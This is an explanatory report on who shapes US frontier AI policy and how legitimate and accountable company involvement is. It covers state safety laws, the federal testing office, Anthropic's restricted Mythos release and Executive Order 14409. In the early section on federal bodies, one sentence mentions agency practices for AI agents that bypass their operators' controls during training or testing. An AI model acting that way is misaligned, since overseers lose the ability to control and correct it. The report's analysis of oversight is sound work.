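# Legitimacy and accountability when AI companies help governments shape frontier AI policy

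## Who makes frontier AI policy, and what part do AI companies play?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trained on a very broad body of data, they can write, program, answer questions in science or medicine and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step direction. Only a handful of companies build them. In the United States, the most important for policy are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips these models run on, takes part in many of the same policy debates.

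Two main kinds of government policy affect these companies. Deployment policy sets rules on whether, when, to whom and under what conditions a company may release or use a model, such as a law requiring developers to report accidents. Industrial policy uses subsidies, tax credits, procurement, energy supply or ownership to favour an industry and steer it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an example, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 to tie data centres' tax benefits to efficiency standards. Companies give officials advice, evidence and sometimes wording on both kinds of policy. Because they also have a great deal of money at stake in both, people disagree about when such help is legitimate and who answers for the result.

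### The American bodies that decide

Congress can pass statutes that bind every developer in the country, and it can override state law (preemption). The president can move faster by executive order, but an order mainly directs federal agencies. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary pre-release review of new models. The Commerce Department controls exports, including exports of advanced chips. The National Security Agency (NSA), a signals-intelligence agency, brings knowledge of hacking and defence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the NSA joined two civilian agencies in October 2026 in issuing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The states can legislate where Congress has not.

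The federal office closest to the models is small. The Biden administration created it inside the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its main work is testing models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the office's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before their public release, focusing on national security. The agreements are voluntary, so the office sees only what the companies agree to show it.

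It does this on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press account, describes an office that had lost staff and stopped publishing its findings on models, which led members of Congress to ask why. Commerce hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry; other people think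 that closeness to the president could bring the office more money and influence.

### A ladder of involvement

Company help to government takes many forms, and it is useful to rank them by how much of the final decision ends up in the company's hands. From the lowest rung to the highest:

1. Answering questions. Members of a consortium that NIST convenes gave feedback on the October 2026 incident practices.
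2. Public comment. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent the White House written proposals for its AI Action Plan, in reply to an open request.
3. Lobbying. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
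4. Supplying draft text. Anthropic published a transparency framework and recommended it to legislators as something they could apply at state, federal or international level.
5. Editing a government draft. After pressure from technology companies, New York's governor and legislature rewrote a frontier AI bill that the legislature had already passed.
6. Signing a joint commitment. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump on AI regulation.
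7. Doing the regulator's testing. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, built a chemistry test called DualChem in partnership with CAISI, so that agencies can judge the risks of models in that field, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
8. Deciding alone. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos was too dangerous as a hacking tool for general release, and restricted who could use it.

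The middle rungs overlap in practice. A company that lobbies against a clause and sees it removed has in effect edited the draft. A company can also be on several rungs at once, and Anthropic appears on at least four. The height of a rung measures control, not wrongdoing. The example on the top rung is a company holding back its own product, but a company that releases a model where no law applies has also decided alone, and that happens far more often.

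### Why governments ask for help

The most obvious reason is that the company controls who can see a model before its release. This creates what economists call an information asymmetry, in which the seller knows things about the product that the regulator does not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can crash-test cars, publish the data and set standards from it because it can get hold of the cars. An unreleased model, by contrast, exists only on its developer's computers, and officials examine it on terms that the developer accepts. Independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test models or audit safety practices, are in the same position. Companies can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted, even while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly recommend such evaluators.

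AI agents have widened the gap. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act. Older methods check the final answer, such as whether the agent booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will catch only by reading every step it took. Before release, the developer holds the record of those steps.

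The second problem is expertise. CSIS points out that only a few firms have the computing power, technical skill and money to work at the frontier, so largely the same companies (it lists Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI) gave input on every American and European framework it compared. State offices start from almost nothing. New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI oversight office in September 2026, a little over three months before the law it enforces takes effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). This dependence may be partly avoidable. Britain spends about eight times as much on its testing institute as the United States does, though the leading laboratories are mostly American, so part of the American shortage of expertise comes from a budget decision.

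AI can also change faster than laws take effect. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill in June 2025, but companies don't have to comply until January 2027. In the nineteen months between, Anthropic built Mythos. Its reported ability to find thousands of software flaws on its own led the White House, which had opposed AI regulation, to consider reviewing models before release. Lawmakers who know that a detailed rule will be outdated by the time it takes effect tend to write a looser one and leave the detail to developers, as the state laws clearly show.

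### The state frontier-safety laws

California first considered a strict bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have put duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report. California Assembly staff said the bill took "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Companies were still divided over it. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic was an early supporter but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach.

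New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 build on the same design. All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on those whose yearly revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

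| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
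| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

Much of the judgement stays with the developer. Under the California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, each large developer defines the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, assesses its own models against them and may black out trade secrets before publishing. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the public will get a yearly summary without names. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. According to CSIS, the state bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. Companies therefore influenced these laws partly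 through what they were already doing, and no lobbying register would show that influence.

The states differed on outside audits. The first version of the RAISE Act required large developers to use third-party evaluators and protected whistleblowers, but the final version dropped both provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul said she changed the bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", a phrase from her signing memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. Both accounts may be true, since companies can fairly object to a vague draft, and a company that wants no audit can use the same objection.

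The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* kept the audit requirement. It bars any financial interest between developer and auditor and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. As in California, the industry was divided. Anthropic supported the law and sent representatives to the signing, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

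Penalties in New York and Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, so publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

Outsiders have trouble telling which companies these laws cover because they have to estimate the compute that went into a model, a figure its developer knows. Using public estimates of training compute from May 2026, CSIS concluded that only three models passed the 10²⁶ line, all of them from xAI or OpenAI. Yet New York's registration portal is for large developers "including OpenAI and Anthropic", according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's statute directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether people outside the company could verify who is covered.

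### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute governs frontier AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state rules the White House considers cumbersome. The September accord asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but it is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

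Several bills are under consideration. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws, leaving states free to set stricter rules. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

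Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they have not settled whether a federal law should displace state ones. Any bill will need either the signature of a president who has urged the industry towards "self-policing" or enough votes to override his veto. In the meantime, the binding duties to plan for catastrophe and report accidents come from the states. California's already apply, and the first of New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027.

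## When is a policy that companies helped to write legitimate?

Elected legislatures passed the state frontier-safety laws, which closely follow what the largest developers were already doing. Whether that similarity makes the laws less legitimate depends on which of two senses of "legitimate" one means, and people often switch between them.

An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and press people to follow them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) note in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that most disputes are normative. People who quarrel over the World Trade Organization, for example, are arguing about whether it has the right to rule, which opinion surveys can't settle. Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. Voters may distrust a sound bill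 that a company proposed openly, and they may accept a bad one because nobody told them where it came from.

Normative legitimacy is a lower bar than justice. A legislature can have the right to make laws and still make poor ones, and that right gives people a reason to comply even with laws they dislike. So a developer that thinks a legitimate reporting law is badly designed should file its reports and campaign for a better law. Likewise, critics of a company-backed statute that is legitimate but weak should try to amend it rather than treat it as void.

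### Input, output and throughput

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divides arguments for a government's authority into two kinds. Input legitimacy comes from responding to what the governed want ("government by the people"), and output legitimacy comes from solving their common problems ("government for the people"). Under both, government must serve the common good, and institutions must protect that aim from self-interested officials and from special interests that use politics to enrich themselves.

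When a company helps draft a policy, its wishes may crowd out those of voters, which damages input legitimacy. But the company also knows its models better than anyone else does, so its help may produce a rule that works, which improves output legitimacy. The usual defence of company involvement in AI policy relies on this second effect. Scharpf would not consider that defence sufficient, because he holds that strength in one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for weakness in the other.

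De Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, go further and reject output legitimacy as a measure of democratic standing. They argue that good performance makes a government desirable but has no bearing on whether it is democratically legitimate. They have a point. If a company's lawyers somehow imposed an excellent safety rule on the whole country, the rule's quality would not give them the right to impose it. Still, an agency that consistently fails at the job Congress created it to do has a weaker claim to obedience. Good results are probably better understood as a requirement for legitimate rule-makers than as a source of their right to rule.

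Scharpf adds that the need for justification grows with the interests at risk. A law that changes the format of an incident report needs little justification, but a law that decides who may release a model like Mythos needs much more, as does a tax break worth billions.

Input and output legitimacy leave out how officials turn demands into rules. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls the quality of that process throughput legitimacy, or governance "with the people". Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether policy-makers have to account for what they do and by how transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups the process is. They add that a good process cannot make up for a bad result or for shutting citizens out, but a bad process can cast doubt on a result that is good and popular.

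The four criteria can also conflict. An office that invites every interested party to comment on an AI rule may hear mostly from businesses, because they have staff to write comments. The process is then open but lopsided, and Schmidt and Wood warn that including too many participants of one kind can do harm.

### Minimum standards and public reasons

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which have no electorate. For a national government, which has one, it is best read as a minimum. The standard has three conditions. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver significantly better. And it must not depart grossly from its own stated procedures and goals. The more fully an institution meets these conditions, the stronger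 its claim to legitimacy, though in unusual circumstances it might miss one and still deserve support.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the standards for legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose checking something easier to observe: whether the institution releases the information outsiders would need to find out. If it persistently refuses, that alone creates a presumption against it. By this measure, the decision to stop publishing CAISI's findings counts against the office, however good its testing is. Officials could reply that a detailed account of a model's hacking ability would help hackers, which is a fair reason to withhold some findings but not all of them.

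They also want outsiders to be able to dispute who does the overseeing and by what standards. An agency that answered faithfully, but only to the companies it tests and a few senators, would be accountable in a sense, but to too narrow a group.

The American philosopher John Rawls offers another test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. Officials deciding such matters should give reasons that people of any religion or moral outlook could share. Rawls meant this for constitutional essentials and basic justice, so a rule on releasing AI models falls outside its strict scope, but the idea is useful for ordinary laws too. For example, a company that wants federal law to override state AI laws could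 argue that one national standard would be easier to enforce, which is a reason anyone can weigh, rather than that the company would save on compliance staff.

A competent lobbyist can nearly always find a public reason for a policy that a client wants for private ones, so the test filters arguments but not motives. It still does some good, because a state attorney general can check and dispute a claim about enforcement. Some philosophers prefer a looser version, in which people need only agree on the decision and may have different reasons for it, so it hardly matters who wrote the draft. For example, a large developer could support compulsory audits because they burden smaller rivals, while safety groups support them because they catch mistakes, and the law would pass the test.

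### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official, agency or company, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct (information), the forum can ask questions (debate) and reach a verdict (judgment), and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal, such as fines or dismissal, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes waste, for example, usually has to leave the punishment to parliament. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if no one ever imposes them, distinguishes accountability from a courtesy briefing.

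This definition excludes two things that AI companies and governments often present as accountability. Publishing a safety framework is transparency, which gives a forum information but doesn't guarantee that any forum will examine it. Replying to a consultation is participation, which happens before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what someone has already done. Sending proposals to the White House did not make OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accountable for the AI Action Plan. When a legislator adopts a company's wording, the legislator is accountable to voters for the resulting law, but the company usually isn't accountable to anyone.

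*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses both Rawls and Bovens to assess current AI governance. Rost rated six arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories, on legitimacy, accountability and four other questions, using a scale from "strong" to "failing". The Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI rated "strong" on accountability because the agency reviews evidence before approval, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. Sentencing software, though simple, rated "strained" on both legitimacy and accountability because trade-secret law keeps its workings from the defendants it affects.

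Across the six cases, legitimacy was harder to secure than the power to correct a system or the ability to keep oversight running under stress, both of which improved more readily where institutions were well designed. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses. The sample also cannot show whether powerful AI weakens oversight or whether the most powerful systems happen to have the weakest institutions around them. But the sentencing case shows that legitimacy can fail for ordinary legal reasons, long before a system becomes too complex for its overseers to understand.

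### The argument against company drafting

With these ideas in place, one can state the objection to letting AI companies draft policy as an argument:

1. People who must live under a rule should have an equal share in making it.
2. Whoever writes the first draft sets the agenda and the defaults, and so gets more than an equal share.
3. AI companies have a large private stake in the rules on AI.
4. So a rule that an AI company drafted is suspect.

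The conclusion is that such a rule deserves suspicion. Showing that it has no authority at all would take a further argument.

The principle of equal shares has a long history. Rousseau thought laws bound citizens only if citizens took an active part in making them, and many democratic theorists still hold that a decision is legitimate only if everyone relevant could take part on equal terms. One reply is that citizens choose the legislature as equals, that the legislature can reject or rewrite a company's draft, and that political equality does not require every citizen to help draft laws. Scharpf makes a similar point about independent regulators, whose powers an elected majority can revoke by ordinary legislation.

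The reply works well for a law's main choices but less well for its details. Buchanan and Keohane observe that much of what a modern state does never comes to a vote, and that voters' influence weakens along the chain of delegation until it is merely nominal. Frontier AI laws delegate a lot: California's legislature voted to require danger thresholds but left the companies to set them. It is also unclear who "must live under" such a rule, since developers have the legal duties but everyone else bears the risk if those duties are too weak. Equality therefore gives both the companies and everyone else a claim to a hearing.

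Political science has most to offer on the power of the first draft. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists supply labour to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, so a lobbyist who brings research, political intelligence and staff work lets an ally do more on an issue the ally already cares about. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, which would be odd if their purpose were to change minds or buy votes. It also fits the evidence that little money changes hands for votes. One study the paper cites put the extra contributions behind a vote on the 1985 farm bill at $180. Writing a bill for a legislator fits this account of lobbying very well.

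This partly defends company drafting, since the legislator has sold nothing and gets more done for constituents. But Hall and Deardorff's model shows how other constituents can lose. In it, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. Suppose the legislator has 100 hours, cares equally about both, and makes one unit of progress per hour on either. Without help, each side gets 50 units. Now a lobbyist offers to add *m* hours of work for every hour that the legislator spends on the lobbyist's issue. A unit of progress on that issue then takes the legislator 1/(1 + *m*) hours instead of 1, or half an hour when *m* = 1.

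The effect on everything else depends on how readily the legislator trades progress on one issue for progress on another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is high, say 2, the legislator shifts time to the lobbyist's issue, which rises to 133 units while everything else falls to 33. If it is low, say 0.5, the legislator shifts some time to other issues, so the lobbyist's issue rises to 83 and everything else to 59. If the lobbyist instead gave the legislator 50 hours without matching, both would rise to 75.

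Hall and Deardorff treat the size of this effect as an open empirical question on which the ethical answer depends. They conclude that even in the better cases the subsidy conflicts with equality, because only groups with money can offer much of it and business predominates in federal lobbying. Representation suffers, in their words, "without individual representatives being compromised", which may be why legislators and voters see the same meetings so differently.

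So if lobbying works as a subsidy, it doesn't corrupt legislators, but the complaint about agendas still stands. The subsidy theory also assumes that the lobbyist and the legislator want the same thing, which is doubtful for AI. Hall and Deardorff concede that the aims of lobbyist and legislator can differ on particulars, and that the lobbyist may then mislead. A legislator who cannot tell whether a definition of "frontier model" would cover next year's products would struggle to notice being misled.

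Companies have a private stake in the policies they help write. Defenders of their involvement reply that everyone who lobbies has a stake, and that the First Amendment protects companies' right to petition the government. Both points are true, but the right to petition doesn't oblige officials to adopt a company's text or conceal who wrote it. A rule requiring officials to disclose who wrote their drafts would still leave companies free to write them.

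Another reply is that rival companies check one another, and events in May 2026 partly support this. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for a voluntary system of pre-release testing, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies also build advanced models, joined the investor David Sacks in urging Trump not to sign the order. Trump postponed the signing, and the companies were clearly not acting as a cartel. But the lobbying happened in private phone calls, so outsiders could not weigh the competing claims. The check also only set some firms' interests against others', so no rival has a reason to object when all of them want the same thing, such as keeping trade secrets out of published reports.

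The argument therefore justifies suspicion. Comparing cases in which the same rule was made in different ways makes it easier to see how much of that suspicion a company can remove by being open.

### One rule, four routes

Suppose a rule requires developers to give government testers 30 days with any new frontier model before release, and to fix any serious hazard the testers find. Suppose also that the rule is a good one. It could come about in four ways.

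In an open rulemaking, Congress has authorized an agency to set such rules. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, answers the main ones and issues a final rule that courts can review. With a named company draft, a developer writes the rule as a bill and publishes it under its own name. A senator introduces it, critics testify, and Congress passes it unchanged. With a secret company draft, the same developer writes the same bill, but the senator presents it as the work of the senator's staff, and Congress passes it by the same vote. With a private pledge, the leading developers publicly promise to follow the rule, without any vote.

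The table rates each route on the three kinds of legitimacy and then on Bovens's conditions. The ratings on Bovens's conditions show how far whoever wrote the rule has to answer for it. The agency wrote the rule in the rulemaking, and the companies did in the other cases.

| | Open rulemaking | Named company draft | Secret company draft | Private pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
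| Throughput | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Output | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Information | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Debate | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Judgment | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Consequences | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake because, on Schmidt's account, a good process cannot make up for missing input or poor results.

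The named company draft does better on input than the rulemaking because elected legislators voted on the company's text, whereas unelected officials wrote the agency's rule under a power that Congress had granted earlier and in general terms. The company's draft does worse on process because its opponents had to respond to someone else's text, and those without lawyers may have struggled to respond at all. The company could also decline to answer awkward questions, and it would lose little more than some credibility if the bill turned out badly.

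The secret draft would produce the same results as the named one, because the words are identical and the testers would find the same hazards. Anyone who defends company drafting only by its results therefore has no reason to prefer the named draft. But secrecy keeps voters from knowing whose wishes their senator was serving, and it keeps committees from asking the company why it chose 30 days instead of 60. It would also make a bad draft harder to repair, because without the company's name on the bill, rivals and critics would not know where to look for an exemption the company had slipped in for itself.

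Everyone who takes on a duty under the private pledge has agreed to do so, a merit that the table does not show. In the tradition that runs from John Locke, consent is the main source of rightful authority. But the public, which bears the risk, has agreed to nothing, and the companies can withdraw. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related point about Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. The panel can make Meta's use of its power fairer but cannot justify Meta's having that power, and Abiri expects the same limit to apply when AI companies write "constitutions" for their own models.

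### Whom the public trusts to set the rules

The discussion so far concerns the right to rule, not whether Americans believe that companies or officials have it. Surveys show that Americans have little confidence in either.

In a YouGov poll of 1,001 people on 18–21 July 2023, 82 per cent said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov ran the poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that, in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, people tended to think AI companies would not manage the technology responsibly by themselves. They wanted companies and government to share the task, and more of them saw the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it.

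Polls also find low public confidence in government on AI. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a poll of 1,005 registered voters on 23–26 January, found that 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, in which two-thirds said that government policy "certainly or probably" would not make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Large majorities also thought that companies encourage the use of AI partly to give themselves more power.

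People still want the government to act. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an AP-NORC poll, taken before the November midterms, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party was better at handling the issue. Kahn cites a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, which reported in May that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. That figure deserves some caution because of the group's position, though it fits the other polls.

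One result looks out of line. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 54 per cent of 1,002 registered voters, interviewed on 15–18 May, said the tech industry should have "a great deal of responsibility", against 51 per cent for the federal government and 39 per cent for state governments. The gap between the industry and the federal government is within the margin of error. Responsibility is also different from authority, since a voter could think that companies should fix the problems they cause and still want them to have no say over the rules. None of these polls measured whether people would accept a law that a company had drafted and Congress had passed.

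Abiri argues that lawmakers should aim for public recognition directly, since accurate and safe systems do not earn it by themselves. Abiri recommends setting AI rules in institutions the public already treats as authoritative, explaining them in terms people find familiar and credible, and giving people a real way to challenge them before an impartial reviewer. The polls cast doubt on the first recommendation. If most voters doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, having a federal agency write a rule instead of a company may do little for public confidence, even where it improves the rule's actual claim to authority. A right of challenge looks more promising, because a person can use it without trusting whoever wrote the rule.

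## How did companies shape the US rules for releasing new models in 2026?

Between April and September 2026, the United States gained two voluntary federal arrangements for releasing powerful models. Under an executive order, developers may show a new model to the government before releasing it. Under an accord, six companies have promised to check their own models and let outsiders check them too. Officials and company leaders worked out both arrangements largely in private, without a vote in Congress, after a decision one company made on its own.

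| Step | Who proposed it | Who influenced the text | Who decided | Who could see it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos, April | Anthropic | No outside part reported | Anthropic | Chosen users saw the model, the public saw the announcement | Anthropic, to no public body |
| Draft order, May | White House officials | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly argued against it | Trump | Some companies, then everyone through a leak | Trump |
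| Executive Order 14409, June | White House officials | Industry complained about the review period | Trump | Everyone | Trump and the agencies he instructed |
| Review framework, August | Federal agencies | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft | The administration | Companies the White House invited | Several officials, with no single office in charge |
| White House accord, September | Zuckerberg | Nvidia's Jensen Huang and House Speaker Mike Johnson | Six companies and Trump | Everyone, once signed | Each company, to its own board |

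### Anthropic keeps Mythos back

In April, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to organisations it had selected, so they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June it said 150 more organisations in 15 countries would get access, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

No law required Anthropic to limit access or told it whom to choose. Its choices affected many people who had no say in them, because a bank with access could fix security holes that a bank without access did not know about. Anthropic explained its decision publicly, but no forum of the kind Bovens describes could require it to say why one organisation got access and another did not. The company can fairly answer that a general release would have given attackers access too, and that no public body had the power to choose for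 it. That is a good defence of holding the model back, but a weaker defence of one company drawing up the list alone. The June order later offered the government a part in such choices.

Mythos also changed which officials shaped AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a large role after its release, and the order the White House drafted that spring put his department in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws.

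### The order that Trump called off

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on planes. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reconstruct the order's contents from a leaked draft. Most of it told federal agencies to defend their own networks. The part that worried industry invited developers to show advanced models to the government for up to 90 days before release. The drafters anticipated the complaint that this amounted to licensing, and added a sentence ruling out any compulsory licence or clearance.

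Trump said he postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Semafor, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the three succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied the account of his role, and Meta and xAI had not responded to Axios when it published. It is also unclear in what capacity Sacks spoke with Trump, since Frazier and Rozenshtein describe him as the former White House AI czar, while Axios called him Trump's AI adviser.

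The calls are the most obvious explanation for why Trump was ready to sign on Wednesday but not by Thursday lunchtime. However, one of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case the callers were encouraging a view he already held. The sources may have had reasons to blame one another, since the administration was divided over the order, with Bessent reportedly in favour.

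Some of the objections were good. A developer that submits to a 90-day review releases its model later than a rival that doesn't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, which would have strained a testing office as small as CAISI. An industry source asked whether a company that had handed its model to Washington could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

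The order's supporters included OpenAI and Anthropic. Days earlier, more than 60 figures from Trump's movement, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to go further and make testing compulsory. They lost to people who could phone the president on the morning of the signing. Semafor also reported that the White House had approved of OpenAI seeking regulation in the states. If so, OpenAI had informal permission to promote the kind of law that federal lawyers had been ordered to challenge.

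### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, a change that Politico, quoted by Semafor, called the industry's "latest victory" over heavier oversight. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases. The sentence ruling out licensing was unchanged from the leaked draft.

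Shortening reviews from 90 days to 30 may have reduced testing less than it seems. If companies kept releasing two models a month and all of them qualified, testers would have six models under review at any time with 90-day reviews, and two with 30-day reviews. The same staff would spend the same number of hours on each model either way. But they would have fewer days for slow work, such as following up an unexpected result or waiting for an outside expert, and less slack when three companies release models in the same week.

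*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text published in the Federal Register, sets up the review in stages. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, uses classified tests to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the early, limited release to partners.

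The order gave agencies 60 days to design this framework "with AI developers", and the same passage gave no role to anyone else outside government. The companies were therefore involved on the president's instruction, and nobody had to lobby for that in August. The tests cover only hacking, so they would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws.

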